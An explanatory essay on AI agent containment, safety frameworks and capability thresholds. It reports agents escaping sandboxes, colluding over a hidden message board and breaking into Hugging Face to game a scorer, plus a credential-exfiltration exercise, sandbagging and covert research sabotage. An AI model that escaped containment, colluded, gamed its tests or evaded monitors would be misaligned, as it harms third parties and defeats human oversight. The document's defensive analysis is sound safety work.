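# Containing AI agents, and the dangerous capabilities that would justify restricting their deployment

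## What is an AI agent, and why might its use be restricted?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The language model, like the one in a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser or a command line, that carry out the actions the text specifies. Companies use agents to write software, do research and serve customers. Because an agent can take actions, its errors and misuse can do damage that a chatbot's cannot. Developers and governments have two main ways of limiting that damage. They can limit what an agent is able to reach, which is called containment, or they can withhold or restrict models above a certain level of ability, which requires someone to decide where to set that level.

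People use the word "agent" loosely. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that speakers at an Anthropic developer conference kept using it without a definition, until one of the company's staff offered "models using tools in a loop". Willison adds that people outside technical circles still associate the word with travel agents and replacement employees. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draws a distinction that is more useful here. Programmers set the sequence of steps in advance in what the guide calls a workflow, while an agent's next step depends on the model's own output. The guide recommends agents for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, which also means that nobody can check the steps beforehand.

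### An agent fixing a program

Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a programmer asks an agent to find and fix the fault. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. A conventional program called the harness puts together a prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and finally the programmer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the programmer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in the shop's folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model.

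The prompt now includes the list of files, and the model's next output may be a call to open the one that calculates tax. The model may then edit that file, run the shop's tests, and make another edit if a test fails. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. One request from the programmer can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the programmer doesn't have to look at any of them.

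The model only produces text. Everything the agent does to the shop passes through the harness and the tools, so a limit placed there can hold whatever the model outputs. What the agent can reach depends heavily on its credentials, the passwords and access keys its tools use to identify themselves to other computers. Fixing a tax rule requires very little access, but an agent that runs under the programmer's own account, with no further limits, can do roughly what she can, such as read the neighbouring folders, publish code to the live shop, and perhaps query the customer database.

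A user who knows only that an agent runs in a sandbox may also misjudge what it can access. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool, and Bolin warns that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

These harms can occur without any ill will. Anthropic warns that errors can compound as an agent builds on its own wrong steps, and advises developers to test agents extensively in sandboxes and to set stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds. The legal blog Inside Privacy warns in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* that the more autonomously an agent works, the harder it is for a person to step in before a failure does harm.

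### Weights, and who runs the model

The harness and the model are separate. Anyone can read and modify the Codex harness, and users can connect it to any service that accepts requests in the right format. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run the model.

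Some developers publish that file, which makes the model's weights "open". Anybody can then download the model, and the developer can neither recall it nor monitor what people do with it. With closed weights, customers send text to the developer's computers and receive text back, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. The International Institute for Sustainable Development notes in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

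Deployment can also be external, meaning release to customers or the public, or internal, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems. Internal deployment calls for caution too, because an agent used internally may work close to the things a company most needs to protect, such as model weights or the code that trains the next model. Outsiders also see little of internal use, which Bengio and colleagues list among the main gaps in public knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers significant agents that are deployed only internally.

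### Two routes to catastrophe

The case for withholding a whole model rests on far greater harm than a broken shop, which can be remedied with a backup. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets a somewhat lower bar: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

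Harm on that scale could come about because a person uses an agent to cause it, or because an agent causes it without anyone having asked. The skill that finds a fault in the shop's code can serve a criminal who is looking for faults in a bank's. It could also serve an agent that, in the course of some quite innocent task, breaks into a system its user never mentioned. Bengio and colleagues call the first kind of risk malicious use and place the second under malfunctions. (They have a further category for systemic risks, such as effects on employment, which neither containment nor a limit on ability does much about.)

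For malicious use, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of causing harm compared with a stated baseline. As a hypothetical example, if 2 in 100 novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 5 in 100 can do it with the model as well, the uplift is three percentage points. The result depends heavily on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Comparing it with everything available today, including other companies' models, would often make the same model look less dangerous.

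A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a capability the model has, and the two routes to harm need different safeguards. OpenAI lists several against a malicious user, including training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and limiting access to people the company has reason to trust. OpenAI also lists arguments it might make about safeguards against a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend. The model might be unable to carry out the harm on its own. It might reliably apply human values, or reliably follow instructions that rule the harm out. People and other AI systems might oversee it well enough to catch the harm in time. The last argument, which relies on containment, is that the system's design might leave the model no channel through which to act.

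Safeguards for one route can be almost useless on the other. Vetting customers does nothing about an agent that goes wrong while the developer is using it internally. A sandbox does little about a person who only wants advice, because it is designed to let the agent's answers out and the person can then act on them.

### Why developers look at capability

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do without being asked. A model can cause harm that nobody asked for only if it has both the capability and the propensity to do so. A developer with strong evidence that a model's propensities were harmless could therefore, in principle, stop worrying about this kind of harm, however capable the model was.

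That evidence is hard to get. Karnofsky described the science of detecting and controlling such behaviour as young, with no clear date by which it would be reliable. Just over a year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in deployment. Even if models behaved the same way in both, tests could miss rare behaviour because deployments involve many more runs. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs would include no disasters about nine times out of ten, yet a company that ran the agent a million times a day could expect a hundred disasters daily.

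Evidence about capability is more useful here because it does not depend on guessing anyone's intentions. A model that cannot do a thing will not do it by accident, and will not do it for a criminal either. So a developer that is unsure of propensity can assume the worst about it and ask what the model would be able to do in that case. (When OpenAI describes the ability of a model to survive and copy itself without human help, it counts the ability whether somebody instructed the model or the model acted on its own initiative.)

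A drawback of this caution is that a well-behaved model may face the same restrictions as a badly behaved one. Propensity also still matters, because a model might perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, and so distort the measurement of its abilities. OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper bound. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add propensities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

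### Containment and thresholds

Containment consists of limits, enforced from outside the model, on what an agent can reach, change, copy or communicate with. The agent in the shop might get one folder, a test copy of the website and no access to customers' records. Containment requires attention to the agent's setting but no theory of the model's character. Bengio and colleagues distinguish three features of the setting, which are how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the agent can access, and which actions it is permitted to take. An agent with access to cloud computing has ways to obtain more computers or copy out its own weights that a customer-service chatbot lacks. But restricting access also makes an agent less useful, since an agent without access to the shop's code cannot fix it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that companies may come under pressure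 to skimp on such limits where they are slow or expensive to develop.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a restriction. In Karnofsky's general form, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary deployment or development waits until they are. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help from it. Karnofsky would reserve such commitments for risks whose mitigation is costly or takes long preparation. If the fix is quick and cheap, he thinks a company should apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

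Containing an agent requires knowing something about its capabilities. A sandbox is software, so an agent that is good at finding faults in software may be good at finding them in its own sandbox. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and could also carry out long sequences of actions undirected, might compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. A harness that contains one agent may not contain a more capable one, so containment needs to be checked again when a stronger model is put into the same harness. With open weights, the developer's containment no longer applies, because whoever downloads the model decides what containment to use, if any.

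Thresholds are not sufficient on their own either, because a commitment must also specify what happens when a model crosses one. For the highest tier, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to stop further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for models of that ability, which it had not yet done. That rule is coherent but expensive to obey, so it gives a company a strong reason not to find that a model has crossed the threshold. It is easier for a company to admit a crossing when workable safeguards exist. Some containment must also be in place before testing, because someone has to run the model to learn whether it is over the threshold, and its ability is still unknown during those tests.

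Developers bring the two together in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. "Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy began as a pilot that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. All twelve described measures to apply at deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Karnofsky, writing when only three companies had detailed frameworks, observed that none had explained how it chose its thresholds. He still defended the haste, because thorough research might take years while the models kept improving. That seems a fair defence of a first draft, but less so now that the law has begun to rely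 on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework, but lets them set their own thresholds.

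## What would it mean for an AI agent to be contained?

People who work on AI use "containment" to mean at least three things: isolating a running system, guarding a model's weights against theft, and keeping a whole technology under human control. A company can do one of these well and another badly.

Isolation is the oldest of the three and comes from writing about the "AI box". Researchers expected that even testing a machine as clever as a person might be dangerous, so they asked what sort of box would let them study one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, describes the common form of the idea as keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated it as an engineering problem. They define containment as the barriers that stop an AI from taking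 certain actions, such as falsifying its tests, gaining access to more resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in hardware and breaking into computers on the internet. By that definition, disconnecting an AI from the network isn't enough, because it can still tamper with its test results or the machine it runs on.

Frontier safety frameworks often use "containment" to mean securing a model's weights, mainly against theft. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an insider who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government, and outsiders who exploit a company's poor security to reach a model it uses internally. A sandbox around the company's copy does not restrict a stolen copy running elsewhere.

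Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, uses "containment" in a much wider sense, in which even a perfect sandbox would be only a small part. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an Axios interview about his book *The Coming Wave*, he gave aircraft as an example of a contained technology, because strict licensing has made them "unbelievably safe". He wanted governments to license powerful AI systems and to ban AI from some uses, such as election campaigns. He thought humans could keep control of AI because it runs on physical chips and cables, but in a survey for Axios, only 19% of 213 experts were confident that humans would stay in control.

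### Does containment come before alignment?

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone will "contain (secure and control), let alone align" a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. By "align" he means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He uses "let alone" to present containment as the more basic demand.

A good argument for that order is that nobody can yet verify that a model cares about people, but an engineer can check whether a computer has a network connection. Such a limit still works if alignment has failed, and it gives researchers a chance to discover the failure before anybody gets hurt. Babcock and colleagues make a similar case. They don't think containment is a long-term solution, but they value it as a tool for testing and developing systems with sturdier safety properties, such as a disposition to let people find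 and fix faults in them.

One argument is that containment can't be separated from alignment, because an agent is useful only through the access it has, and a barrier can't tell good uses of that access from bad ones. An agent allowed to edit an online shop's tax rules can also edit them wrongly. The more access an agent has, the more depends on how it behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own practice in roughly these terms. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains broader access.

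Suleyman seems to accept much of this. In the same essay he says that people will have to contain and align such systems together, "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to take part. He also proposes building field-specific systems with real restrictions on their autonomy, because he expects these to be easier to contain and align. So "containment first" is good advice about what to rely on while a model's alignment is unknown, but not if it means that a developer can finish containment and then turn to alignment.

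### A working definition

For a running agent, IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes a definition from OpenAI. The company draws "a strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use", and builds its systems to enforce that boundary even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. That covers what the agent may affect and how hard it may try. A fuller definition also has to settle whose actions the limits cover and how anyone would notice a breach:

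*An agent is contained if it, and anyone acting through it, can affect only a specified set of things, even when they try to affect others with a specified level of skill, and if its operators would notice in time should the limits fail.*

Containment has to cover anyone acting through the agent, because harm may not start with the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes guarding against the model, its users, and outside attackers who work through something the agent reads or connects to. Users can also be deceived. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving the company's coding agent a task that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from its user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Limits on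 access to the network, or to the folder that held the credentials, would have worked regardless of who was at fault.

The specified set should list what the agent may affect, with everything else out of bounds. A list of prohibitions is weaker because capable models are good at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down", as Anthropic puts it.

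Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to estimate how good AIs of different abilities would be at finding particular kinds of security flaw, and then to choose between light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment restricts even the messages an AI can send to people, to keep it from persuading an operator to do something dangerous. Nobody can test a company's claim that its agent is contained unless the company says what the containment is meant to withstand.

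Strictly speaking, an agent could be contained with nobody watching it. But operators who would miss a breach have little basis for saying that there hasn't been one. Users are often in a worse position still. Willison (2026) complains that suppliers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. (He thought Anthropic's account a fantastic exception.)

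### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose the shop's programmer wants to keep the agent away from customers' records. She can write "do not open the customer database" in the prompt, which makes the model less likely to try. Or she can run the agent under an account that has no login to the database, so that any attempt fails. Anthropic makes the same distinction between instructions, training and classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs or outputs), which shape what an agent tends to do, and limits on its environment, which determine what it can reach.

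An instruction that worked for one model may fail for its successor. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI told an experimental model to work only through Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model found a way to post on public pages of GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI said its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met such a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying.

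Some limits look enforced but still depend on somebody's judgement. In Anthropic's coding agent, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to run it in the sandbox. A tired user or a persuasive piece of text can therefore cause a command to run outside it. The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

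Enforced limits sometimes fail because of software bugs or configuration mistakes. But engineers can look for these problems before they deploy the agent, and a fix stays in place regardless of what text the model later reads.

### The layers

No single limit covers everything an agent might do, so operators combine several.

Computing isolation separates the programs an agent runs from the rest of the machine. A light sandbox restricts the requests those programs can make to the operating system, while a virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system. Both depend on the isolating software being secure. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues found that every major product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. More recently, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that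 agents testing OpenAI's defences escaped from virtual machines, after which the company reported the flaws and had them fixed. Isolation also makes agents harder to supervise. Some of Anthropic's corporate customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the answer was that the isolation containing the agent also kept the security software out.

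File limits determine what the agent can read, change or delete. Cowork users choose a folder and can let the agent only read its files, also change them, or both change and delete them. The agent can still do damage inside the folder. It may also read a file where somebody has planted hostile instructions, and if those instructions are saved to its memory, it reloads them every time it starts.

Network limits determine which other computers the agent can contact. They usually block everything except a list of approved addresses, but the agent can still do whatever those addresses allow. Physically disconnecting a data centre would close that gap. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (Lowyat.NET) that research teams would then have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra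 security would be worth it.

An agent's credentials determine whose authority it acts with. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine, so they can't leak from it. The agent instead gets a temporary token with narrower powers, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. The agent can still misuse any power the token grants.

For consequential actions, such as deleting data or publishing code, an operator can require a person's approval. This safeguard depends heavily on the person's attention. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests its coding agent made, and that they reviewed requests less carefully the more they saw. The company now also offers a classifier that makes these decisions automatically. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

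Limits on what an agent can reach are also distinct from limits on what it may decide. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, calls the first "least privilege" and the second "least agency", and notes that a system can have one without the other. An agent that screens job applications might have access to only a single folder of CVs and still be free to reject every applicant.

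Developers limit contact between agents because an agent with little access could ask one with more access for help. In training, OpenAI lets agents communicate only with other agents it has authorised. Its testers still found a hidden channel between tasks meant to be isolated, and the company added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. Even when contact is authorised, Anthropic warns, a main agent may trust text from a helper agent more than it would trust a web page, even if the helper has just copied the text from that page.

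Logging lets people work out what an agent did, but doesn't directly prevent anything. It works only if the agent can't alter the records and the action looks wrong afterwards. Anthropic notes that if an agent follows planted instructions and sends data to an approved address, the log shows a successful, authorised request. Babcock and colleagues suggest security boundaries inside the container to stop an AI from disabling its "tripwires", the alarms that detect dangerous behaviour, or finding out what they are.

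Shutdown limits how long a breach can go on. It can't retrieve data that has already left, and it works only if a person or monitoring system triggers it. A shutdown that relies on the agent's own program to stop itself is closer to an instruction than an enforced limit.

### What an agent can reach

An agent can affect many more things than it is allowed to contact. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to contact only a log service, where it records its work. The log service sends old records to a backup server, which has a login to the customer database because it copies the database every night.

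agent → log service → backup server → customer database

The agent has permission to contact only the log service, but its reach also includes every system it can contact indirectly through that service. The log service can contact the backup server, which can contact the customer database, so the agent's reach includes all three. If the programmer removes the connection between the log service and the backup server, the agent's reach shrinks to the log service alone, although its permissions haven't changed.

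This is a worst case. A connection helps the agent only if it can get the service to use that connection on its behalf, either because the service offers this as a normal function or because the service has a flaw. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of taking control of any given service. To get to the database it must take over both the log service and the backup server, which has a chance of 1 in 100 if the two are independent. Now replace it with an agent whose chance is 1 in 2 for each service. Its chance of getting to the database is 1 in 4. It is five times as likely to succeed at each step and 25 times as likely to succeed overall, so a chain of services that looks safe with one model may not be safe with the next. (If the two services share the same flaw, the chain is hardly better than a single service.)

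OpenAI ran into this problem after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company cut many of the connections from its training systems but kept some to services for metrics, logging and authentication. When it had agents attack the new setup, they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had already aimed to prevent a break-in at one service from automatically giving wider access.

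Anthropic's Cowork must contact the company's own servers to work, so their address was on the approved list. An outside party showed that files from a user's folder could leave through that address and end up in a stranger's Anthropic account, without any service breaking. Anthropic responded by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token. It had treated approved lists as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as a grant of every function available at that address.

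### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which the company calls the blast radius. It says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

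Suppose an agent fails badly in 1 task in 1,000 and can do at most $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is at most $10 a task. Its successor fails badly in only 1 task in 10,000, but the company has connected it to live systems where it could do $1 million of damage. The expected loss is now up to $100 a task, ten times the earlier maximum, even though failures are ten times rarer. Someone who looked only at the failure rate would think the agent had become safer.

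Containment limits the damage an agent can do. If the company restricts the successor's access so that it can do no more than $50,000 of damage, the expected loss falls to $5 a task without any change to the model. If there is no acceptable way to limit the damage, the remaining option is not to deploy the model. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

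Multiplying the likelihood of a failure by the size of the damage can treat a frequent small loss and a rare ruinous one as equal, even though a shop can absorb a $10 loss on every task more easily than a single loss that bankrupts it. There is a good case for giving the size of the damage extra weight when assessing the catastrophes that motivate capability thresholds. Likelihood is also harder to estimate than damage, since a newly released model has no long record of failures.

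### How Anthropic and OpenAI contain their agents

Anthropic's account covers products that customers already use, and how strongly each agent is isolated depends partly on how well its typical user could supervise it. On the chat site claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code, the coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. Its users are mostly developers who can read the commands it proposes, so Anthropic at first relied on asking their permission. When they began approving almost everything, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent read files, confines its changes to the working folder and blocks the network by default. Requests for permission fell by 84%. Cowork's users can't be expected to judge commands, so Anthropic gave them a virtual machine whose limits are always on.

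With that design, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. The company says this made little difference to security. It also reports that the widely used isolation software held up in all three products, and that the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself.

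OpenAI's account of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. The limits are strict partly because models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Models still need to learn to use the web, so OpenAI built an offline substitute from stored pages. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

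Much of this protection goes away at the second stage. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. This makes sense only if evidence of good behaviour has accumulated by then.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has built to stop models during research. Each research job registers and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job. This doesn't require the cooperation of the job's own code, which may keep running but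 gets nothing more from the model. Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. OpenAI says output ends at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test of that figure and hasn't said how often it has used the system.

### Containing an agent and detecting a loss of control

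Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. The second claim is a little too strong, since access restrictions can contain an agent even when nobody is monitoring it. But she is right that containment and control are different tasks, and that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

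An agent can cross a boundary while people remain in control of it. For example, it might reach a website because of a mistake in the network settings, then stop as soon as someone tells it to. People can also lose control of an agent that never crosses a boundary. Transformer describes how a model that helps write the code for its developer's experiments could quietly alter numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. It would need only the access it already had, so the sandbox would stay intact and nothing odd would appear in the network records.

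Detecting that kind of behaviour requires evidence about what the model is doing and why. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's method. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if its written reasoning includes the plan, so during training and again before deployment, OpenAI measures how easy the model is to monitor.

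If an agent does cross a boundary, it matters how quickly this is detected. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its newer monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for.

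OpenAI said in August that its teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, should make the shutdown itself much faster. Its 35 seconds are counted from when the instruction to stop arrives, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

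## Can containment hold against a capable agent?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue mathematically that nobody could contain a machine far more intelligent than the brightest humans, because that would take a calculation no computer can perform. Their argument predates the agents people now apply it to. The proof is short and correct, but it shows less than the title suggests.

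### The argument from the halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program will halt. (If there were one, a programmer could write a program that consulted the procedure about itself and then did the opposite.)

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a similar procedure for harm. Harm(R, D) would take any program R and any input D, and would always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether running R on D will harm people. Containment would then be simple, since an operator could run a program only when the answer was no. They show that there is no such procedure as follows:

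1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every T and every I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

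Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, predicting whether the machine will do harm is as hard as predicting whether programs in general will.

However, particular cases can still be settled without a general procedure. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a fixed size that write as many symbols as possible before halting. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known program with five states was the best possible, because about 40 rivals might still have halted. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was, with a proof that a computer could check. This came 35 years after the program was discovered, which shows that such proofs can take a long time.

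The result also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. An operator who cares only about safety can drop the second requirement. She could use a checker that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "can't tell", and run only the programs it labels "harmless". The theorem does not rule out a checker of this kind that never lets a harmful program through, though it would also block many programs that would have done no harm.

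More important, I and T in step 3 are harmless only because the isolation works, and an operator can rely on isolation too. She can limit what an agent's outputs are able to do instead of predicting what the agent will do. Suppose the online shop uses an agent that can only mark each refund request "pay", "refuse" or "ask a person", while a separate program caps every payment at $50. As long as the cap works, the shop knows it can lose at most $50 on a request, even if it knows nothing about how the agent works internally.

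Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about highly restricted programs, and cite train scheduling as a success. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world, and that nobody can restrict it that tightly without giving up the benefits. They also follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in thinking that any channel of communication is risky. These worries are reasonable, but they concern how much access a useful agent needs and whether its barriers will hold. The halting problem can't settle those questions, and the agents of 2026 provide better evidence on them.

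### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the two models most involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended to isolate them from one another, but both kinds of isolation had already failed in May.

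| Date in 2026 | Boundary crossed | When OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet | The internal team saw instances at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents in a test take control of an internal service | An alert came the next day, but staff let the test continue; an outage on 4 July led to a new investigation |
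| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | After an alert on 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert came the same day |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes ("workers") that handle Hugging Face's datasets. It took them under 13 hours to go from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and copied some private test material to a public page. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

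METR investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, and estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority did neither. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that found a way out could post it on the board for the others.

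These numbers are estimates. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact what it didn't want published, but METR reports that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

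METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so those agents had no need to break into another company.

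OpenAI wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it deliberately ran the agents without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, namely the classifiers, the instructions and the automatic reviewer. In later experiments, the company found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, although this result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary work. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers if their number fell in proportion, but it probably wouldn't, since many of the agents joined because others had.

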